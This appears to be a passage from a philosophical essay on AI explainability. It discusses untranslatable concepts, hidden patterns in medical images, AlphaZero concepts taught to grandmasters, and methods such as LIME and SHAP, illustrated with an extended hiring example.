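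A specialist can read all five pages of the proof line by line, so its length is not an obstacle. She may accept every line and still not understand why the construction works or what else it could be used for. But she can study the proof until she does, and she could not do that with a 200-terabyte proof.

Many mathematicians worried in 2026 that AI was producing results faster than people could understand them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, complained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's 2027 rules require every submission to include a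 video of an author explaining the work.

Explaining a proof is harder than checking it, because the person explaining it has to know what the parts are for. Mathematicians can follow some very long proofs by grouping the steps into lemmas, which are intermediate results, and remembering only what each lemma establishes. But the colouring proof consists mostly of separate cases, and nobody has found a way to group them into a few meaningful results.

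A model's reasoning could be like either kind of proof. The Network's intermediate conclusion that April "will probably leave soon" works like a lemma. It sums up several facts about April, and Herbert can think about it without retracing how the Network reached it. People may be able to understand long reasoning that has many such stages, but they may not understand reasoning that runs through thousands of unrelated cases.

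It is hard to show that people will never be able to follow reasoning of the second kind, since someone may yet find a new grouping. A short new proof of the colouring result would not show that people can follow the old one, though it would explain the result. Similarly, a simpler route to April's rejection might not be the one the system took. The next section discusses this problem.

### Whether a concept could be untranslatable

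Baum and colleagues suggest that a system's concepts might resist translation, but add that the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted whether such a claim is meaningful. His argument, from *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), goes roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who has a conceptual scheme has a language that expresses it, and two schemes differ only if people cannot translate between the languages.
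2. To recognise sounds or marks as a language, we need grounds for thinking that some of them express beliefs, which can be true or false.
3. We cannot work out what speakers believe without knowing what their sentences mean, or what their sentences mean without knowing what they believe. To make a start, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own lights, and match their sentences to ours on that basis.
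4. To match their sentences to ours in this way is to translate them.
5. We therefore have no grounds for recognising something as a conceptual scheme unless we can translate much of it.

Davidson concluded that we can make no sense of a completely untranslatable conceptual scheme. He also considered partial failures, where we can translate most of what a stranger says but not the rest. We could put this down to unfamiliar concepts or to unusual opinions, and Davidson thought that no evidence could force us to choose. He therefore denied that partial failures give us a clear idea of different conceptual schemes, but he did not deny that such failures happen. A hiring system, for example, could have mostly familiar concepts and a few that no human phrase captures.

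Critics object that the argument is about what we could recognise, and something may exist that we could never recognise. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered people whose mental age never rises above nine. They can talk and form beliefs, but they will never understand Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, a philosopher who claimed that people could understand everything would be wrong. We may be in the same position relative to some other kind of being.

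Nagel's example is a good reason to think that people might never be able to understand some concepts. The people in the example could still translate much of what we say, so it is not a case of total untranslatability.

Davidson's first premise does not fit well with a model like the Network, which has no language. Researchers can show by intervention that one of its states tracks something and affects the output, even if they have no word for what it tracks. But they would need to understand at least some of its states to have grounds for calling the process reasoning, because otherwise they could not distinguish a system with wholly alien reasons from a system with no reasons.

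In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) face a similar difficulty with language models. They are open to alien minds with contents unlike ours, and ask what evidence anyone could have that such minds exist.

The Rulebook's category G is unfamiliar but translatable, since anyone can define it by listing the forms that belong to it. The same is true of every category that a system could apply to this application form, because the number of possible inputs is limited. The list could be very long, but it would never have more than 1,048,576 entries.

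A list leaves out anything its members have in common. In G's case they have nothing in common, so Herbert would not be missing anything. Images are harder because there are far too many possible images to list, and the ones that a network groups together may share something that people have never noticed.

### Patterns in medical images and photographs

Radiologists widely assumed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks could do it very well. The networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member,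 so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The researchers then tried to find out what information the networks were using. Models given only a patient's body-mass index scored 0.55, and models given only the diagnoses scored at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and build raised the score to no more than 0.65. Removing the information about bone density from the X-rays made little difference. In most cases, one ninth of an image was almost as useful as the whole. The networks still worked on images stripped of everything except fine detail, in which people could no longer make out any anatomy.

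Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several explanations for these results but could not name any feature of the images that explained them, so this is a case of inaccessibility rather than incomprehensibility. They also allowed that a combination of many features might be partly responsible. If so, each feature might be ordinary, and the difficulty would be how many there are.

Later work suggests ordinary explanations. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects what networks predict about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks were less accurate about race and did not work as well at other institutions. Experiments suggested that they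 predicted race indirectly, through known differences between the groups of patients. Neither study fully explains the X-ray results, since Lotter's factors account for only part of the effect and the other study used a different kind of image.

People did learn to see what a network had found in photographs of the retina. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell patients' sex from such photographs with an AUC of 0.97, though eye specialists knew of no visible difference. For *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network on the same task and looked at which parts of the photographs seemed to influence it. They formed 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes might differ. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. For example,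 the blood vessels in men's retinas were longer overall and had more branches.

The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they had done no better than chance or than people with no expertise. Afterwards they did much better. The task had seemed impossible only because nobody had known what to look for. But the network may also use differences that nobody has found, so the ophthalmologists did not necessarily learn all its reasons, or even its main ones.

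Some predictive patterns are too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with an experiment on small photographs of ten kinds of things.

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another label at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network answered "cat". To a person, the photograph still showed a dog.
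3. They did this to many photographs and trained a new network on them, using the new labels.
4. They tested this network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The labels were unrelated to anything people could see in the training photographs, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, or they would not have helped.

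Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for everything else, and f(x) is the feature's value for photograph x, the average of y × f(x) must be positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to each photograph. The faint patterns were useful but not robust.

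These patterns come closer to an alien concept than anything in the X-rays or the retinas. Still, people miss them partly because they are faint, and software can make them visible by increasing the contrast. People may also be slightly sensitive to such patterns already. In experiments by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), participants were asked which of two subtly altered photographs looked more like a cat, for instance, and they chose the one altered towards that category more often than chance would predict.

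A person could also make some use of the pattern without having a concept for it. For example, a person could be told, truthfully, that a photograph contains a certain faint texture and that this texture is common in photographs of cats. Anyone with the right software could check both claims. People would have no sense of why cats and the texture go together, but this would make the explanation nonintuitive rather than incomprehensible.

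### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In medical imaging, it is often unclear what a network has detected or whether it matters. Chess is easier to study because programs play far better than people, and a good move leads to better results whether or not anyone can explain it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any games played by people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its network.

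Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have. They first compared the activity in the layers of AlphaZero's network for its own games and for games between grandmasters. In one layer, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, so at least 412 directions appeared only in AlphaZero's games. The number of directions is a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but the difference suggests a partial gap of the kind Davidson's argument allows.

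They then searched for individual concepts in three stages.

1. They took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and others that it considered and rejected. They looked for a pattern v that was at least as strong in the network's activity at every point in the preferred sequence:

   minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity after move t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after the same number of moves in a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping this sum small makes most of the entries zero.

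2. They found positions that illustrated the concept and used them to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in such positions. They kept concepts that helped it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

3. They checked whether they could rebuild the pattern more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

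Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts remained. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe any of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
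|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined performance rose from 25% to 47%. It improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero would have first moved it further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called its bishop move "clever" and explained what was wrong with his own.

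He could state that reason in ordinary chess terms, since provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. AlphaZero's novelty is in how it combines such ideas and when it applies them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common, and warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concepts.

The results are encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that four people is a very small sample. They also note that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for surprising moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but chose a different move in a later puzzle for the same concept. Others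 mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then decided against it. The researchers speculate that these players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies.

The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so the experiment cannot show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. It also does not show that the discarded concepts are too hard for people to learn, since many may have been useless or have applied to only one position.

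A grandmaster could also learn to find the right moves without being able to say why they are right, much as a cyclist learns to balance. This would be learning, but Herbert needs a reason he can state and examine. If his company's system had a concept with no human name, its developers could show him applicants who fit it and others who do not, and he might learn to tell them apart. He would then know what the system had detected about April. To decide whether that quality should count against her, he would also need to know how people with it had done in the job.

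## Explaining a model's output with a simpler substitute

Baum and colleagues think none of the three obstacles rules out reason explanations. They point out that people's explanations of their own actions are useful even though they often only approximate far more complex processes. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain. If a model's reasoning is complex, they think someone could approximate it too. Even if the model does no reasoning, someone could still interpret its behaviour from outside, because its outputs depend systematically on its inputs.

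Baum and colleagues propose building a second, simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations as the first for applicants similar to April. People would have to be able to attribute reasons to this substitute, and Herbert would then receive the substitute's reasons. They leave a full account of such approximation to others, but cite an existing method, LIME, as a good example of how it could work.

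### How LIME works

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The software takes the case to be explained and makes many altered copies. For a photograph, it greys out different patches. For an application form, it changes some of the answers.

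2. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs.

3. It gives each copy a weight π, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original case.

4. It fits a linear model g to the results:

   g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the features of a copy z. The software chooses the numbers w that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the original model.

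5. It shows the user which features have the largest numbers w, and which output each one favours.

In the best-known example, a classifier had learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background, and nobody had to understand the classifier's internal workings to find this out. The wolves in its training photographs had stood in snow, so it would have failed on a wolf in a meadow.

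Baum and colleagues regard such results as good starting points for reason explanations, but not yet as reason explanations themselves. Someone still has to work out which feature of the highlighted part mattered. If LIME highlights a giraffe's neck, the model may have answered "giraffe" because of the neck's length or because of the pattern of the coat.

### Two roles in one number

The applicant whose mother bribed Yale shows what a single number can hide. Let Y be 1 if an applicant went to Yale and B be 1 if there was a bribe, and suppose that a system hires anyone with a positive score on this invented formula:

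score = Y × (1 − B) − 0.5 × B

| Yale | Bribe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both facts present, the score is −0.5. Removing the bribe raises it to 1, while removing Yale changes nothing. "Without the bribe, she would have been hired" is therefore true, but it doesn't distinguish the bribe's two roles. The bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her, which lowered her score by 1, and it was also a reason against hiring her, which lowered it by another 0.5.

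In the original example, Herbert is a man of low moral character. He agrees with the system that the bribe cancels the value of the degree, but he counts the bribe itself in the applicant's favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. He can't discover from the merged explanation that he and the system agree about one of the bribe's roles but disagree about the other.

LIME would not separate the roles either. If it counts only the original case and copies with a single change, the best linear model is 1 + 0 × Y − 1.5 × B. The bribe gets the full 1.5 points, and Yale appears irrelevant. If it counts all four combinations equally, the best linear model is 0.25 + 0.5 × Y − 1 × B, and Yale now seems to have helped her. The result depends on how quickly the weights π fall as copies become less similar to the original, a setting somebody has to choose.

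A richer substitute could include a term for the combination, such as Y − 0.5 × B − Y × B, which gives exactly the right score in all four cases. But as with the two bribery formulas compared earlier, we can't tell from the outputs whether the bribe cancels the degree or a degree obtained by bribery is a further reason against her.

### What a substitute does to each obstacle

When a model has no reasons, a simpler substitute still appears to provide them. The support vector machine worked by hand earlier accepted exactly those applicants whose two numbers added up to less than 4, although it never added them. A substitute that adds the numbers would match every decision, but the sum would not be the machine's reason for any of them. Both numbers did contribute to the output, through the distances, but the substitute wrongly presents each one as a separate consideration. Herbert could still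 use the rule to describe the machine's behaviour, and ask whether applicants with low totals really do better.

When the reasoning exists but is hidden, the substitute may give the wrong reasons. The Network inferred that April would probably leave soon from four facts about her, including her good grades. Changing any one of the four would put her on the shortlist, so LIME would count all four against her. Herbert might conclude that the system penalises good grades. For an applicant who was likely to leave and also had too little experience, no single change would alter the decision. If LIME tested only single changes, it would give every feature a zero, and its explanation would include neither of the Network's two reasons for rejecting the applicant.

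Substitutes are most likely to work when researchers have uncovered the model's reasoning but it is too complex for anyone to follow. Researchers can then compare the short version with the full one and see what is missing, which they cannot do when the reasoning is hidden. If three considerations account for most of April's score, a list of those three is a fair summary. But simplification removes whatever is long or unfamiliar, and that may be what mattered. Suppose the Rulebook rejects April because of an exception to an exception. A substitute containing only the general rules would shortlist her, and one that left out the exceptions but still rejected her would have to do so for a different reason.

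This also limits the comparison with people's explanations. A recruiter who mentions only two of her twelve reasons omits part of her reasoning, whereas LIME replaces the model's calculation with a different one. People sometimes give reasons that played no part in their decisions, but those explanations are faulty too.

### Rationalisation or idealisation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A simple substitute that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other substitute gets the black box's output wrong in some cases, and it can rely on different features even when it gets the output right. Herbert can run both systems on April's form to check whether their outputs match, but a match would not show that they rely on the same features.

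Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen have called such explanations "fool's gold". In *Justifiability and AI*, they and Julian Savulescu argue that LIME is supposed to provide motivating reasons but provides a rationalisation instead. In their example, a bank refuses Steve a loan. LIME finds a linear model that would also have refused him, and the bank tells Steve a story based on that model's numbers. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different numbers, because a linear model can match a nonlinear one near a single applicant but not across all applicants.

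Steve's and Stacey's numbers can differ and both be accurate, just as a hill can have different slopes in different places, so the difference is not a good objection by itself. The more serious difficulty is that a slope shows how the output would change if the input did. As the bribery example shows, we can know this without knowing what counted for or against someone.

Fleisher states the critics' argument as follows.

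1. The substitute does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes gives a different output.
3. A substitute with both features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Such explanations therefore do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, though no such molecules exist. A more accurate equation exists, but students still learn something true about gases from the simple one. Biologists have also explained why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model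 in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. These assumptions are far from true, but they help biologists separate the long-term benefit of returning favours from everything else that affects bats.

According to Fleisher, LIME's falsehoods are useful in similar ways. They make the substitute model simple enough to understand. They mark some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, as the ideal gas law does with the attraction between molecules. They also direct attention to the patterns people care about. A loan applicant, for example, usually wants to know what a small rise in income would achieve, not what would happen if everything about her were different.

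This is a convincing reply to the claim that a substitute must be worthless because it works differently from the original. But Fleisher takes understanding to be a grasp of causal patterns, which the gas law provides without giving any motivating reasons. His defence therefore supports LIME as a source of causal explanations, which is how Graff thinks people should regard it. Fleisher also accepts that a bank owes a refused applicant a true account of what drove the decision, so if the bank cites her low income, the decision must have been based on her low income.

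Setting an influence to zero can also hide something Herbert needs to know. Molecular attraction makes little difference to a gas at ordinary pressures, and physicists know when this stops being true. In the bribery example, LIME with single changes gives her Yale degree zero influence because the bribe cancelled its effect. Without the bribe, the degree would have been the main reason for hiring her. Herbert could not tell from the zero that anything had been cancelled.

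### When explanations disagree

Another popular method, SHAP, borrows a technique that game theorists use to divide a joint cost or gain among the people who produced it. It adds the facts about an applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each fact makes to the score. In the bribery example, adding Yale first raises the score from 0 to 1, but adding it after the bribe changes nothing, so SHAP credits Yale with 0.5. The bribe lowers the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1.5 if it comes second, for an average of −1. The two numbers add up to the actual score of −0.5.

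For the same applicant and the same formula, LIME with single changes gave Yale 0 and the bribe −1.5. Neither result is an error, because SHAP averages over situations that include applicants with no bribe, while LIME used only small changes to the actual case. But if Herbert asks whether Yale counted in her favour, SHAP's result implies "yes, somewhat" and LIME's implies "no". In fact, Yale would have counted in her favour if the bribe had not cancelled it.

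Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree in practice. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare at the moment, but replies that the field is new and that scientists are used to choosing between rival models by how well they predict. Comparing predictions will help when one substitute predicts the black box's output better than another, but not when two methods describe the same behaviour equally well and differ only about how much each input contributed to it.

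Even a single method can give different answers. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a bank that runs SHAP twice on the same applicant and model. There are usually too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates its averages from a random sample, and the two runs may list different features as important. Such variation lets companies choose which explanation to give. A bank could tell a woman how much more she would have to earn to get a loan, and leave out that the model would have approved her if she were a man. The explanation would be true, and she would have no reason to suspect there was another. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could go further and build a biased model that gives unbiased results on the artificial copies LIME and SHAP create.

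Martens and colleagues also warn that a convincing explanation can make people trust a wrong output because they mistakenly believe they understand the system. The apartment experiments described earlier provide some support for this worry, since people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its price for an unusual apartment. Those participants had the model's real formula, but with a substitute, Herbert would also have to notice when the explanation itself was wrong.

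### Reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb attribute reasons to the model's own units instead of using a simpler substitute. They start from a mathematical theory in which reasons can be added together, like forces. The method can be applied, for example, to a network that recognises handwritten digits.

1. Choose a set of labelled images. Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024.

2. Run the network on each image and list a unit's activation every time. This list is the unit's reasons vector, r.

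3. Choose a proposition A, such as "the image shows a 3". The theory identifies it with the set of images for which it is true.

4. Give every image the same probability. Then multiply the probability of each image k by e^(rₖ), where rₖ is the unit's activation on that image, and rescale so that the total is 1 again.

5. Calculate how strongly the unit speaks for A:

   strength = ½ × log(odds of A after step 4 / odds of A before it)

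Suppose two of four images show a 3. A unit has an activation of 2 on both of these and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e², so the strength is ½ × 2 = 1. If the unit were more active on the other two images, the strength would be negative, and the unit would count as evidence against a 3. Researchers interpret a group of units by adding their vectors.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested these interpretations by intervening on 20 units at a time in one layer of the network. The network classified over 99% of new images correctly. In the first experiment, they showed it a digit and changed the units that counted most strongly against that digit. They set each to m − 3a, where m is the unit's average activation and a is its activation on the current image. For every digit except 1, the network's answer then changed in every case. This is fairly weak evidence, because a large enough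 disturbance might make a network give a wrong answer whatever its units stand for.

In the second, harder experiment, they tried to make the network give a chosen answer, such as "2". They showed it a different digit, set the 20 units that most strongly supported a 2 to m − 5a, and counted how often it answered "2". The success rate was about 60% for seven of the ten digits and lower for 3, 4 and 9. Random answers would have succeeded about 10% of the time, so the vectors had identified units with a specific effect. Training a network to have stronger reasons raised the rate to between 60% and 80% for every digit. In a small language model, changing ten units reversed the classification of about 98% of the film reviews that the model had originally classified correctly.

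These results do not yet amount to motivating reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb study reasons for believing a proposition, and in the digit experiments the propositions were the possible answers. The results therefore show that a unit supports "this is a 3", but not what about the image supports that answer. A reason would be something like "there are two open curves on the left". The strength of a unit's support is also an average over many images, so a unit may strongly support a 3 in general but play no part in a particular decision.

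Any unit has a reasons vector, including a unit in a network with random weights. Even the Scorer has something similar, because each applicant's similarity to a bad hire, including April's, is a number that correlates with how good the applicant is. A vector alone therefore does not show that a model reasons in steps.

The method would be more useful to Herbert for a different kind of proposition, such as "this applicant will leave soon." If his company knows which past applicants left early, researchers could look for units that indicate this and test by intervention whether they affected April's result. On the functional view, finding such an effect would be good evidence that her likely departure was one of the Network's motivating reasons. But the researchers would have to think of that proposition first, and the tests so far involve small models and easy tasks.

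### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start, so no approximation is needed. If the company used the bribery formula itself to score applicants, Herbert could read both roles of the bribe from it. Decision trees, short lists of rules and formulas with few terms can all be read this way. She argues that for many tasks they are about as accurate as black boxes.

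Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found no clear one. *Justifiability and AI* favours readable models for critical decisions, but points out that they are hard to build for text and images, and that in some cases an equally good simple model may not exist. A readable model is promising for a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, but not for whole CVs unless people first decide which facts to extract from them.

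Babic, Cohen and Savulescu object that a model isn't trustworthy just because people can read it. They imagine a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who read the rule would trust the algorithm less. But the example is a good argument for readable models if the aim is to help Herbert, who wants the system's reasons so that he can find the bad ones. The rule about sports cars might go unnoticed for years inside a black box.

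### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor recommends examining what a system's decisions do instead of searching for its reasons. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich or hold back some racial group, she thinks that is enough to justify a political response, whatever produced them. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. In a related argument, presented in MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

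*Justifiability and AI* proposes asking for normative reasons instead of motivating ones. Suppose 100 patients are waiting for a kidney. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the algorithm puts all the white patients first. This order seems hard to justify, and we can tell that without opening the black box. Appeal judges similarly assess whether the reasons in a ruling are sound, without trying to find out what really motivated the judge who wrote it.

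This approach works well for detecting bias across many decisions. Herbert's company could compare how often Black women and other applicants with similar records make the shortlist. It is less helpful for deciding about April. Someone could write a respectable justification for rejecting her and another for keeping her, and Herbert could not learn from either whether the system had detected something he had missed. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanations. One of those purposes is to show people who were turned down what they could change.

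Others defend opaque systems because they expect better outcomes from them. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients. Buijsman replies that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so a more accurate system improves outcomes only if people know when to follow it.

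People often misjudge when to rely on a system's advice. In a study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own but only 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that people can also rely on a system too much. In his study, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates, and those helped by an 85% accurate system did worse than those helped by a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on the candidates and seem to have left more of the thinking to the system.

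These studies show that accuracy does not guarantee good decisions, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of what people need to rely on a system appropriately. He proposes avoiding systems that do most of the deciding and leave a person to check the result. In his view, people should use opaque systems only in ways that let them explain the final decision without referring to the system.

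For Herbert, this could mean replacing the ranking with prompts. The system might suggest that he look up how long earlier managers with April's combination of strengths had stayed. If the records showed that most had left within two years, he would have his own reason, which he could weigh against her merits and April could dispute. The company would lose the benefit of any pattern that Herbert could not confirm.
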